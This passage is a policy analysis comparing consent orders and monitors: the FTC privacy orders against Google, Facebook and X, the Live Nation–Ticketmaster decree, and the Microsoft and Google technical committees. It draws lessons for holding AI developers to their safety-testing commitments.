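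The ruling on "provision" would help a regulator in such a dispute, because a developer that had promised to provide safety testing could not easily argue that it had kept a laboratory open and let its staff decide whether to test anything. The regulator would still have to show how much testing was enough. The contract could use the surgeons' criteria for trauma care, but AI testing has no equally settled standard. Tests that were demanding in 2025 may also be trivial for the models of 2029, so a promise to keep testing "at current levels" would lose its value much faster than a nurse-to-patient ratio.

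Dogwood is also in a better position to confront HCA than the OpenAI Foundation is to confront OpenAI, because the Foundation holds shares in the company and their boards overlap. Dogwood received cash, and its conditions keep HCA's people off its board. It still took five years to replace a monitor that kept finding HCA compliant.

The largest difference is that a decline is easier to notice at a hospital than at an AI developer. Residents notice when a ward closes. Mission's emergency department stayed open, but patients, nurses and ambulance crews could still describe what had changed, and federal inspectors could walk in and check. If a developer cuts a two-week test for dangerous capabilities to two days, customers may notice no difference, and a regulator would have to learn of it from an employee or a monitor with access to the test records.

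## FTC privacy orders against Facebook, Twitter and Google

Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Twitter (now X) each settled privacy or security charges with the FTC in 2011 or 2012 and accepted an agency order. Google and Meta build frontier AI, and X belongs to the same group as the AI developer xAI. The government later accused all three companies of breaking their orders, and all three paid penalties. Outside assessors have been checking the companies' internal records for years, but journalists, a university researcher and Twitter itself brought the violations to light, not the assessors.

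| Company | Order in force | Earliest expiry | Penalty for breaking the first order | Penalty as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | August 2032 | $22.5 million (2012) | About 0.04% of 2012 revenue |
| Facebook (Meta) | April 2020, replacing one from July 2012 | April 2040 | $5 billion (2019) | About 7% of 2019 revenue |
| Twitter (X) | May 2022, replacing one from March 2011 | May 2042 | $150 million (2022) | About 3% of 2021 revenue, the last full year Twitter reported |

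Each order lasts 20 years, but that period restarts if the government sues over a violation. Google's order would have ended in October 2031 if the government had not sued in August 2012.

### Google's 2011 order and 2012 penalty

When Google launched a social network called Buzz in 2010, it used people's Gmail contacts to build their public profiles. The FTC's order over Buzz was the first to require a company to run a comprehensive privacy programme, with outside assessments every two years. Within months, the Stanford researcher Jonathan Mayer found that Google was placing advertising cookies in Apple's Safari browser, although it had told users that Safari's default settings would block them.

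Google paid a $22.5 million penalty, then the largest for violating an FTC order and equal to about four hours of its revenue. The case was simple because the order banned false statements about privacy and Google had made one, so the FTC did not have to show that anything was wrong with the company's privacy programme.

### What Facebook's assessor checked

Facebook's first order carried no fine. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, a later filing in the same case, the first order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how private users' information was and required users' express consent before Facebook shared that information in ways that materially exceeded their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and obtain independent assessments of it.

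Facebook designed the programme. It also chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval. In each assessment PwC had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company's size and the data it held, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy. The order did not require PwC to decide whether Facebook had told users the truth.

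Meanwhile, about 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz app made by an academic, Aleksandr Kogan. Facebook's systems let the app collect data on their friends too, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Guardian reported some of this in December 2015, and Facebook asked for the data to be deleted. In its next report, covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC found that Facebook's controls were working effectively, as it had in its earlier reports. The full scale of the leak became public only in March 2018.

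PwC's opinion may have been right by the standard it applied. The data left Facebook through a channel the company had built for app developers, and was misused on other people's computers. Facebook's main protection was a set of rules that developers had to accept. An assessor could confirm that the rules existed, and that staff acted on some complaints, without learning what developers did with the data. The first monitor at Mission Hospital may have had a similar problem.

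PwC could also rely heavily on what Facebook's managers told it. In its later orders, the FTC prohibited findings that rely "primarily" on such statements, which suggests that it saw this as a weakness. The public version of PwC's report was heavily redacted and does not show whether Facebook had told PwC about Kogan.

### The $5 billion penalty and the 2020 order

The Justice Department sued Facebook on the FTC's behalf in July 2019 and settled the case the same day. It alleged that Facebook had told users they could limit their information to friends while letting those friends' apps collect it. The department also alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules on developers unevenly, partly based on how much money each developer brought in. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two, and both dissenters thought it was too weak.

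The $5 billion penalty was by far the largest the FTC had obtained from a technology company, though MPR News' *FTC fines Facebook $5B, adds oversight for privacy mishaps* (2019) expected it to have little effect on a company with nearly $56 billion in revenue the year before. At the 2019 maximum of $42,530 per violation, $5 billion equals the penalty for about 118,000 violations. If a court had counted each person whose data Kogan's app collected as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum would have been trillions of dollars. Facebook negotiated the actual figure and did not admit wrongdoing.

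The new order changed how Facebook had to make decisions. The FTC said the order restructured privacy oversight "from the corporate board-level down". Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and can face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. According to JD Supra, Facebook must also conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document its decisions on risk. The assessor must gather its own evidence and can be removed by the FTC.

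### The FTC's attempt to tighten Meta's order

The new assessor under the redesigned process, the consultancy Protiviti, soon identified several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The FTC cited these problems in May 2023 when it proposed changing the order again. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and of giving some app developers more access to users' data than it had said.

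The FTC wanted to ban Meta from making money from the data of anyone under 18. It also proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps. According to *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), this would have made the assessor "the master of all new launches" on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. This is the closest any of these orders has come to the power OpenAI's SSC has over model releases, though the FTC would have given that power to someone outside the company.

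The evidence for such a drastic change is hard to judge. The public version of the FTC's filing was so heavily redacted that the law firm Wilson Sonsini could not tell what gaps the assessor had found. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, and its allies argued in their *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* that the findings showed the 2020 order had been "ineffective". The American Action Forum, a think tank, replied that the FTC was relying on a 2021 report, the first in a series, and that a newer one was probably due within months. A first report on such a large programme would be more worrying if it had found no problems.

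Meta argued that the FTC could not rewrite a settlement without Meta's consent. Federal judges refused to halt the proceeding, and Meta (2024) filed a response. The FTC then ruled in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that Section 5(b) of the FTC Act let it reopen consent orders, but it does not appear to have adopted the proposed changes. In May 2026, X's lawyers discussed Meta's decree in a filing that cited the 2023 accusations but no newer order. Meta therefore still seems to be under the 2020 terms, more than three years after the FTC called the gaps a substantial risk to the public.

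### Twitter's two orders

Twitter's 2011 order followed incidents in which hackers broke into its internal systems. The order barred the company for 20 years from misleading users about security or privacy, and required an independent auditor to assess its security programme every other year for 10 years, according to an FTC statement quoted in Southwest Ledger's *X Corp. wants FTC to set aside settlement order with Twitter*.

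From about May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter used phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security to target them with advertisements. The practice began about two years into the order and continued through several rounds of assessment. Twitter found the problem and disclosed it in October 2019. Its assessors may have missed the practice because they were examining a programme meant to keep intruders out, and so had less reason to look at how Twitter's own advertising staff used the data.

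Twitter's $150 million penalty in 2022 came to just over a dollar for each of the more than 140 million users affected. The FTC's four commissioners, two from each party, unanimously approved a new order. It is modelled partly on Facebook's, covers privacy as well as security, and forbids Twitter to misrepresent any material fact to its assessor. The FTC can demand documents or sworn answers on 14 days' notice, without asking a judge.

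### Compliance after Musk bought Twitter

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter five months after the 2022 order took effect. The chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer all resigned within two weeks. A partner at the accounting firm EY, Twitter's assessor, later testified that the whole internal audit team had also left. EY resigned as assessor in early 2023.

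The FTC responded with demand letters, roughly one every two weeks. By mid-2023 X had answered more than 200 requests and handed over more than 22,000 documents, according to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). One letter asked the company to identify every journalist to whom it had given access to internal files, and named four who had worked on the "Twitter Files", a series about how the previous management had moderated posts. X called this an attack on free speech. The FTC was concerned that outsiders might have been able to see users' private data. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that Musk had directed staff to give the journalists full access, and that long-serving security employees had limited that access because they worried about violating the FTC order.

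If Khan's account is right, this is some of the best evidence that an order can affect conduct from inside a company. The employees had a legal reason to refuse the owner's instruction when most of their senior colleagues had left. Safety staff at an AI developer would have a much weaker argument for refusing if an instruction broke only a company policy that the chief executive could rewrite.

The EY partner also testified that FTC staff had seemed to want a particular result before the assessment began, which X Corp. cites as proof of bias. The FTC had some reason to expect problems because the company had just lost its privacy leadership, and after PwC's reports on Facebook, the agency would naturally have wanted a more thorough review. But an assessor told in advance what to find isn't independent, and EY's conclusions would have been easier to attack.

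FTI Consulting replaced EY. According to X, FTI has completed two full assessments and found no material non-compliance. Outsiders cannot check how demanding those assessments were, because X redacted the details and asked the FTC to keep the supporting exhibit confidential.

### X's petition to end its order

X first asked a federal court to change or end the 2022 order. Judge Thomas Hixson essentially said he had no authority to do that to an FTC order, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu*. In May 2026, X petitioned the FTC itself to set the order aside or, failing that, to end it by the close of 2026, before X has to start preparing for another assessment.

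X argues that Twitter "no longer exists" because its owners, managers and systems have all changed. It cites as precedent a 1995 decision in which the FTC set aside an order against National Comics after the company became DC Comics. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), three Democratic senators replied that X had kept Twitter's assets, users and data, and that if this argument succeeded, any company could escape an order by renaming itself. Musk also knew about the order when he bought Twitter.

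X also relies on a California appeals court ruling from January 2026, which held that Twitter's privacy policy had told users about the advertising. The ruling helps X, but the FTC was not a party to the case, and the state's Supreme Court has since agreed to review part of it. When Twitter settled with the FTC, it gave up its right to contest the order's validity.

X's own figures weaken its cost argument. X says the order has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022 and diverts engineers from building AI. According to the sworn statement attached to its petition, $15.6 million of this went to lawyers and auditors. The rest is 13,000 hours of staff time, equivalent to fewer than two full-time employees over four years.

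The FTC (2026) invited public comments in June. Opponents included EPIC (2026), with 14 other groups, and the California Business and Consumer Services Agency (2026), which called the petition a request for a "pardon". Twelve states led by Iowa supported X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The FTC has 120 days under the FTC Act to rule on such a request, but does not appear to have announced a decision.

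X's chances depend partly on who runs the FTC. The petition is addressed to only two commissioners, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 ended the commissioners' independence from the president, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reported. X cites the White House's instruction to review orders that burden AI and the FTC's decision to release Rytr. The agency can again act without a judge if it finds that the facts or law have changed or that the public interest requires a change. A 20-year order therefore protects the public only as long as each administration chooses to keep it.

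### Whether the order reaches xAI

Twitter merged into X Corp. in March 2023. The order covers Twitter's "successors and assigns", so X Corp. inherited its duties. It had to notify the FTC of the merger within 14 days but did not need permission.

xAI is a harder case. It bought X in 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in 2026. The duties to run a privacy programme and obtain assessments extend to businesses that X controls, with some exceptions. They do not explicitly extend upward to a company that controls X. On a plain reading, xAI does not have to have its own models or training data assessed just because it owns X.

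The order could still affect xAI in other ways. If X merged into xAI or transferred the social network to it, xAI would probably count as a successor or an assign. The ban on misleading users also covers anyone who has notice of the order and acts in concert with X. X also has to review any new practice of sharing users' private information, including sharing it with its parent company. The senators' letter describes xAI as X's parent but argues only that the order binds X.

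X complains that a hostile FTC could use the order as leverage over "the whole family of companies". That may be true in practice, since SpaceX and xAI would not want X to face another penalty. A regulator writing a condition for an AI developer should name its parent and sister companies, because developers can move models, staff and data between them quite easily.

Meta and Google raise fewer problems of this kind. Both develop their main AI models inside the business that the order already covers.

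### What the orders require of AI development

The orders regulate personal information, so they affect AI development mainly when a company trains a model on users' data, gives a chatbot access to that data, or tells users how it handles the data. None of them requires a company to test whether a model can help build a weapon, hack computers or escape human control.

The order against X shows how narrow that can be. Check My Ads (2026), an advertising watchdog that opposes the petition, points out that X uses people's posts to train AI models. But the order excludes information that users intend to make public, which includes most posts. If X decided to train xAI's chatbot, Grok, on private messages, it would first have to assess the privacy risks and, if they were material, write a report on what data it would collect, who would receive the data and how users would consent. The order would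 not forbid the training, but X could not mislead users about it.

The order probably does not cover most of Grok's production of sexualised images of real women and children, although the senators cite it as a reason to keep the order. The harm came from what the model generated, and the order also did not protect any publicly posted photographs that users started with.

The order's wording would be useful for AI safety, although it was written for privacy. Before launching a product that poses a material privacy risk, X must record which additional safeguards it considered and why it rejected them. OpenAI's memorandum with California requires no comparable record. X must also report a data breach affecting 250 or more users within 30 days of discovering it, and must answer the FTC's questions under oath. A safety version of these terms would have required OpenAI to record, before its July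 hacking tests, which protections it was leaving out and why. It could also have required OpenAI to report the earlier escapes to California. If the FTC's current inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic ends in settlements, the agency could adapt this text.

### Did the orders work?

If the orders were meant to prevent violations, there is a strong case that they failed. Google broke its order within months. Twitter misused security data for six years, and Facebook's assessor approved its controls while the company was dealing with a major privacy scandal. The penalties may also have been too small to deter violations. Google's was trivial, and a company that expects to pay 3% of a year's revenue, years later, might reasonably take the risk.

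But an order can be useful even after a violation. The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so without the 2012 order it would have had no comparable way to obtain $5 billion from Facebook. The 2011 orders likewise allowed it to penalise Google and Twitter for breaching them. If a consent order failed to stop an AI developer's next unsafe test, it could still make that test expensive, whereas breaking a voluntary framework might lead only to a first settlement.

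The orders also seem to have led the companies to add compliance staff and procedures, though how much is hard to say. Meta said in 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, which is more than the penalty. Some of that money would have gone on complying with European and Californian privacy law anyway. X similarly argues that its own programme "would survive and continue to operate in the Order's absence". If so, the order now mainly adds the outside check, which is the part X most wants to avoid repeating.

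In *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (2026), John Villafranco of the law firm Kelley Drye criticised the FTC for using 20-year terms by default and not seriously reconsidering them for decades. That criticism is fair for clauses tied to a particular technology. But if Twitter's first order had lasted only five years, it would have expired in March 2016, while the misuse of phone numbers was still under way and more than three years before anyone outside the company knew about it.

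## The Live Nation and Ticketmaster merger decree

The FTC imposed its privacy orders after the companies had allegedly broken the law, whereas in 2010 the Justice Department (DOJ) used a consent decree as a condition for letting two companies merge. Live Nation, a concert promoter, and Ticketmaster, a ticket seller, promised not to punish concert venues for using a rival ticketing company. By 2019 the DOJ had concluded that the merged company had been breaking this promise since at least 2012, and in 2024 the DOJ sued to break it up.

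### The 2010 terms

In 2008 Ticketmaster handled ticketing for more than 80% of major US concert venues, weighted by capacity, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010). Live Nation was the largest promoter, hiring artists, booking venues and bearing the financial risk of shows. It was also Ticketmaster's largest customer until the end of 2008, when it began selling tickets itself. It had already won over SMG, a management company with a say in ticketing at more than 40 major venues, because SMG expected more Live Nation concerts in return. Less than two months after Live Nation entered ticketing, the two companies agreed to merge.

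The DOJ and 17 states sued to block the merger in January 2010 and filed a settlement the same day. A judge approved it that July. It contained two structural conditions, meaning changes to who owns or controls a business:

- AEG, the second-largest promoter, could run its own ticketing site on Ticketmaster's software for up to five years and take a permanent copy of the source code. After that, Ticketmaster could not sell tickets for AEG's own venues, so AEG would have to build a ticketing business or hire one of Ticketmaster's rivals.
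- Ticketmaster had to sell Paciolan, a business whose software lets venues run their own ticket sales. Venues with about 7% of major-venue capacity used it. The intended buyer was Comcast-Spectacor, which owned and managed venues.

The decree also imposed behavioural conditions for ten years. The merged company could not retaliate against a venue for using or considering another ticketing company. It also could not require a venue to choose Ticketmaster in order to host its concerts, or threaten to do so.

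The Justice Department's *Final Judgment* (2010) defined these bans narrowly. Retaliation meant withholding concerts, or offering them on worse terms, "for the purpose of punishing or disciplining" a venue. Taking a show to another venue for a better deal did not count as retaliation, and a drop in bookings alone could not prove a breach. The company could still sell concerts and ticketing together. These exceptions were reasonable because promoters move shows for many legitimate reasons, but they meant the department would usually need evidence of what executives had said or intended. The department could inspect records and interview staff, but the decree did not provide for an independent monitor.

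### The alleged breaches at six venues

The Justice Department's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) described breaches at six venues, the latest in March 2019. It withheld the names to protect the venues.

| Venue | What executives allegedly did | What happened to the venue | Ban allegedly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Threatened to withhold concerts, at a 2017 meeting about ticketing | Chose a rival; got no Live Nation shows the next year, though Live Nation had expected to book three or four | Both |
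| B | Warned in 2017 that "you won't see any Live Nation shows" | Chose a rival; Live Nation stopped discussing bookings | Both |
| C | Said the response to choosing a rival would be "nuclear" | One of its executives believed it was on a "black list" | Conditioning |
| D | Said in 2018 that concerts would go elsewhere | Renewed with Ticketmaster despite a competitive rival bid | Conditioning |
| E | Made repeated threats from 2012 | Chose a rival; Live Nation shows fell by almost half on average | Both |
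| F | Suggested that Live Nation book more shows at a nearby competitor | Had already switched to a rival; lost many Live Nation shows over two years | Retaliation |

A threat alone violated the ban on conditioning, even if the venue gave in, as Venue D did. To prove retaliation, the DOJ had to show that Live Nation had withheld concerts or offered worse terms as punishment. The evidence from Venue B was unusually good. Live Nation had been discussing bookings with the arena about once a week and stopped when the arena chose a rival. A month later the arena went back to Ticketmaster for unrelated reasons, and Live Nation began preparing to bring concerts again because the arena was "back in the family". The Venue F case looks harder to prove, since the DOJ described no threat and Live Nation could say that the nearby venue offered a better deal.

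Live Nation denied the allegations and called them six isolated episodes among some 5,000 ticketing deals, according to TicketNews' *Despite Multiple Consent Decree Violations, Live Nation Gets Slap on Wrist*. That would be a low rate if every breach came to light. But the DOJ argued that the company's reputation was so widespread that venues expected to lose concerts if they left Ticketmaster. A venue that expects this will stay without being threatened.

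### The 2020 amendment

The DOJ was preparing to take legal action when Live Nation agreed to a tougher decree in December 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Nation settles with Justice Department, avoiding skirmish over ticketing practices* (2019). The original decree had about seven months left at that point. The court approved the new decree in January 2020, so no judge ruled on the six venues.

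The amendment extended the bans by about five and a half years, to 31 December 2025. Most ticketing contracts last three to five years, and the DOJ wanted an extension that would give nearly every venue at least one chance to choose a ticketing company without threats. The pandemic closed most venues within weeks of the amendment, which used up some of that time.

The DOJ also settled several disputes about wording. Live Nation had contested whether "provision of live entertainment events" covered the concerts themselves or only the services needed to put them on. The Justice Department's *Amended Final Judgment* (2020) clarified that withholding a single show could be a breach, and Live Nation gave up any argument that the government had to identify which shows it had withheld. North Carolina has spent years in court over a similar dispute about what HCA promised not to "discontinue".

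Several changes made breaches easier to find. The DOJ chose an independent monitor, with the court's approval. Live Nation had to pay the monitor and provide them with full access to relevant staff and records. In February 2020 the DOJ proposed Mark Filip, a partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Ticketmaster Entertainment, Inc. et al*. Live Nation had to report any potential breach within seven days of its managers learning of it. At the start of every ticketing negotiation, it had to give the venue a copy of the decree and a notice encouraging the venue to report violations. The notice also waived any contractual duty the venue had to tell Live Nation about contacting the authorities.

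To prove a breach in court, the government now had to meet only the ordinary civil standard. It could also sue up to four years after the decree expired, so the company could not escape enforcement by hiding a breach until the expiry date.

Each violation carried a fixed penalty of $1 million, so the DOJ did not have to prove how much harm a threat had caused. But the decree treated all threats to a venue during one ticketing contract cycle as a single violation, with a separate $1 million penalty for retaliation. Under this formula, the breaches alleged at the six venues would have cost about $9 million, roughly 1% of Ticketmaster's gross revenue from US primary ticketing in 2008. The government could also seek contempt sanctions. A fixed penalty does at least avoid the arguments over how to count violations that make FTC penalties unpredictable.

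The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, criticised the DOJ for extending conditions that Live Nation had persistently violated. In a letter published by TicketNews (2020), it said the DOJ was repeating an old mistake and expecting a different result. It was also disappointed that the public had no opportunity to comment on the amendment. The DOJ maintained that the amendment only clarified and strengthened terms the public could already comment on in 2010.

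### Why the ban was hard to enforce

After the merger, Live Nation earned money from ticketing and also controlled many of the concerts that venues needed. A single concert can bring a venue hundreds of thousands of dollars, so Live Nation had a reason to threaten to withhold concerts whenever a ticketing contract came up for renewal. The decree prohibited such threats but did not remove the incentive to make them. If the DOJ had blocked the merger, Live Nation would have had much less reason to care whether a venue used Ticketmaster. The DOJ considered going to trial to block it, but decided that the settlement would protect competition just as well without the delay and uncertainty.

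The structural conditions did not make up for this. At the 2026 trial, the states put Ticketmaster's share of ticketing at major venues at 86%, according to Crowell & Moring's *After the Verdict*. They used a shorter list of venues than the DOJ had in 2010, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Ticketmaster was clearly still dominant. A structural condition needs less supervision than a behavioural one, but it has to be large enough. A software licence and a business with 7% of the market were modest remedies for a merger of this size. The FTC's study of its own merger remedies found that selling selected assets worked less reliably than selling a whole business.

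Venues were the best witnesses to a breach, but a venue that reported one to the DOJ risked losing concerts and might have had only its word against the company's. An executive at Venue C said Ticketmaster's president had warned that Live Nation would never do a show there, "though he would deny it if I repeated it". These risks help explain why the DOJ was still collecting evidence about events in 2012 when the decree had almost expired.

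An AI developer that promises to test its models before release would have a similar incentive problem, because it could still gain by releasing sooner. Outside evaluators might notice a skipped test, but they depend on the developer for access to its models and perhaps for their next contract. A regulator could borrow from the notices to venues and require the developer to waive any confidentiality terms that stop evaluators from reporting a breach. A structural condition would go further by giving release decisions to people who gain nothing from them. OpenAI's SSC comes close to this, but it belongs to a nonprofit with a financial stake in the company.

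The decree's approaching expiry in July 2020 put pressure on both sides. If the DOJ did nothing, the bans would end and it would have to challenge later threats under general antitrust law. Live Nation faced a public fight over whether it had violated a court order if it refused to settle. The original decree allowed the court to extend it, so the DOJ could ask for more time as part of a deal. California's memorandum with OpenAI has no expiry date, so no deadline will force the state to check whether the terms are working.

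### The federal settlement and the states' verdict

The DOJ and a group of states sued Live Nation for illegal monopolisation in May 2024, while the amended decree was still in force, and sought to separate it from Ticketmaster. Brush (2026) reported in *DOJ Deal With Live Nation Throws Antitrust Trial Into Disarray* that 39 states and the District of Columbia were suing alongside the DOJ by the time the trial began in Manhattan in March 2026.

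On 9 March, at the start of the trial's second week, the DOJ announced a settlement that would let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. OPB's *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case* (2026) reported a 15% cap on Ticketmaster's service fees at certain amphitheatres, a $280 million fund for the states, and an eight-year extension of the consent decree. Live Nation would also limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Live Nation's DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers* (2026) put the new penalty at $5 million per violation.

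OPB reported that Live Nation would give up ownership or control of 13 amphitheatres. The DOJ later described the sale of 13 exclusive booking agreements, according to MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026). AEG, a rival of Live Nation, argued in its comments in *USA v Live Nation* (2026) that the four-year contracts would still lock up about 85% of the market. The DOJ answered that its deal would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win in court, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*.

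Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia continued the case without the DOJ and won. On 15 April the jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing at major concert venues. It also found that Live Nation had monopolised large amphitheatres and forced artists who wanted to play in them to use its promotion services. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, which federal law triples (Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). In July Live Nation asked the judge, Arun Subramanian, to throw out the verdict, arguing that the states had not proved economic harm to venues and that emotion had swayed the jury (Houghton (2026), in *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*).

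As of late November 2026, Subramanian had not ruled on that request or the federal settlement. The states want him to examine Live Nation's contacts with the White House before the deal, including a February call between President Trump and the company's chief executive, Michael Rapino. If the verdict stands, a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027, and the states will ask the court to make Live Nation sell Ticketmaster, which it still owns. Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict* (2026) pointed out that courts rarely order such a sale in cases about a company's conduct. An appeal could last into 2028.

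### Was the decree enforced?

The DOJ can reasonably claim to have enforced the decree. It investigated, obtained tougher terms and made Live Nation pay $3 million towards its costs. Makan Delrahim, then head of its antitrust division, said in 2019 that merging companies "will be held to their promises". The DOJ also found that, despite the alleged threats, venues had already obtained better prices and terms because of competition from other ticketing companies. There might have been less competition without the decree.

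Much of the 2024 case also concerned conduct that the decree did not cover. The decree protected venues' choice of ticketing company, but the jury's findings on amphitheatres concerned artists' choice of promoter. Even perfect enforcement of the ban on retaliation would not have prevented the conduct behind those findings.

But the two cases overlapped, because the 2024 complaint also alleged that Live Nation had broken the 2020 ban on retaliation, according to Mondaq's *State AGs Insist the Show Must Go On*. Crowell & Moring noted that threats against venues were part of the case at trial. The verdict concerned monopolisation and tying, so it does not establish that Live Nation broke the amended decree. The monitor's findings might help settle that, but neither they nor any payment of the $1 million penalty appear to be public. The National Independent Venue Association's *U.S. v. Live Nation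 proposed settlement* (2026) argued that the earlier decrees had failed to prevent the conduct and asked for structural remedies instead.

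## The Microsoft and Google antitrust judgments and their technical committees

The DOJ's monopoly cases against Microsoft and Google ended in judgments that set up technical committees, small groups of outside experts who can examine the company's source code and question its staff at the company's expense. A lawyer made sense as the DOJ's proposed monitor for Live Nation, whose decree concerned threats in contract talks, but checking how software works takes engineers. The committees are the closest precedent for an outside body that inspects an AI developer's systems. Both had strong formal powers, but Microsoft's documentation took so long to get right that the court repeatedly extended the judgment, and Google's committee was still missing two of its five members after five months.

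Neither judgment was a condition of approval, since neither company needed permission for a deal. Microsoft settled after an appeals court had upheld the central finding against it. A judge imposed the Google judgment after a trial, and both sides have appealed.

### What Microsoft had to disclose

In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly against software such as Netscape's browser, which might have let programs run on any operating system, but it threw out an order to break up the company. The DOJ and nine states settled with Microsoft that November, and a year later the trial court entered the settlement as a consent decree lasting five years.

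Much of the decree banned conduct, such as punishing computer makers that installed rival software. Section III.E was more demanding. It required Microsoft to license its communications protocols on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms from about August 2002. These protocols are the rules that a Windows computer and a Microsoft server follow when they exchange messages, for example to fetch a file. A rival that does not know them cannot build a server that works equally well with Windows. Microsoft could withhold parts whose disclosure would compromise security, for example in antivirus systems.

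Microsoft could obey a ban on retaliation by doing nothing, but to license a protocol it had to write a manual that another company's engineers could build from. Someone then had to judge whether the manual was good enough.

### The engineers on Microsoft's campus

Microsoft's technical committee consisted of three experts in software design. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before their appointment, and they could not work for either for two years after their terms ended. Microsoft paid the members and their staff, and if it thought a bill was unreasonable, it had to prove that to the judge.

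The decree, as published by the Justice Department, gave the committee a permanent office at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. Members could interview any employee, copy any document, use the same systems as employees and study the source code. They reported to the government every six months, and immediately if they suspected a breach. PwC had far less access when it assessed Facebook's privacy programme.

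The government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and committee members could not testify, so it would have had to establish the same facts by other means to prove a breach. These limits may have made Microsoft's engineers more candid, but they also made a lawsuit slower and less likely.

Several other states had refused to settle. The separate judgment in their case (Microsoft, 2002) added an internal check by requiring Microsoft to create a board committee of at least three directors who had never worked for the company.

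### Late documentation and two extensions

The committee's engineers tested Microsoft's documentation by trying to build working software from it. They found errors and gaps, and Microsoft fell behind in correcting them. In May 2006, almost four years after the duty began, Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the documentation. According to the Justice Department, Microsoft also agreed to extend the protocol terms from November 2007 to November 2009, giving the government more time to supervise the work, and not to oppose a government request for up to three more years.

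The rest of the decree was due to end in 2007. A group of states asked for more time, and in January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended those terms to 2009 over Microsoft's objection. She applied the test that *Rufo* set for parties seeking to loosen a decree, and treated the late documentation as a significant change in circumstances that justified the extension. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) followed, and the decree ended in May 2011, after eight and a half years.

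The original judgment allowed one extension of up to two years, and only if the court found a pattern of "willful and systematic violations", which it never did. If Microsoft had refused to cooperate in 2006, the government would have had to argue for more time under the court's general power to modify a decree. A regulator would do better to include an automatic extension for every month that compliance is late.

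Extending a decree stops a company from waiting for it to expire, but doesn't make the company comply sooner. The American decree set no fine for late documentation, although the Justice Department had told the public in 2001 that the settlement would provide for "swift resolution of technical disputes". The European Commission, which had ordered similar disclosures in 2004, fined Microsoft €280.5 million in July 2006 for failing to provide them.

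### Did the decree change the market?

When the decree expired, the DOJ called it a success, crediting it with protecting rival browsers and media players and giving web-based and mobile computing room to develop. In 2007, a group of states led by California had argued, based on Microsoft's market shares, that the decree's main terms had little visible effect.

Each side judged the decree by the measure that favored its view. Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers in 2011, so the decree did not end the monopoly. But its purpose was roughly to let rivals compete without retaliation, and Firefox and Chrome grew while it barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for installing them, though they might have succeeded anyway. The duty to disclose protocols deserves less credit than the bans, because rivals lacked reliable documentation for most of the time the decree was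 in force.

### The Google search judgment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive deals with companies such as Apple. He announced remedies on 2 September 2025 and told the two sides to draft a joint judgment. They submitted competing drafts instead and, Mehta wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), "continued to see eye-to-eye on little". Google (2025) asked him to reject the government's version, partly because of how broadly it defined AI products. Mehta issued the opinion with the final judgment on 5 December.

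The judgment runs for six years from 3 February 2026. Google must give qualifying rivals three kinds of help:

- data from its index of the web, including each page's address, when Google last visited it and how likely it is to be spam
- data on how people search, which Google used to build two of its own models, at least twice during the term
- search results and text advertisements for rivals to show their own users, under five-year licences

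Rivals pay only the marginal cost of the data, and Google keeps its algorithms. In the first year a rival can use Google's results for up to 40% of its US searches. The cap then falls, so that the rival has to build its own search engine.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default search engine. According to the text reprinted in *Antitrust* (Picker, 2025), he also rejected general bans on retaliation and on circumventing the judgment because they were too vague for the federal rule on injunctions. A federal judge asked to order an AI developer to take "measures to mitigate risks" would have the same objection.

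### The terms on generative AI

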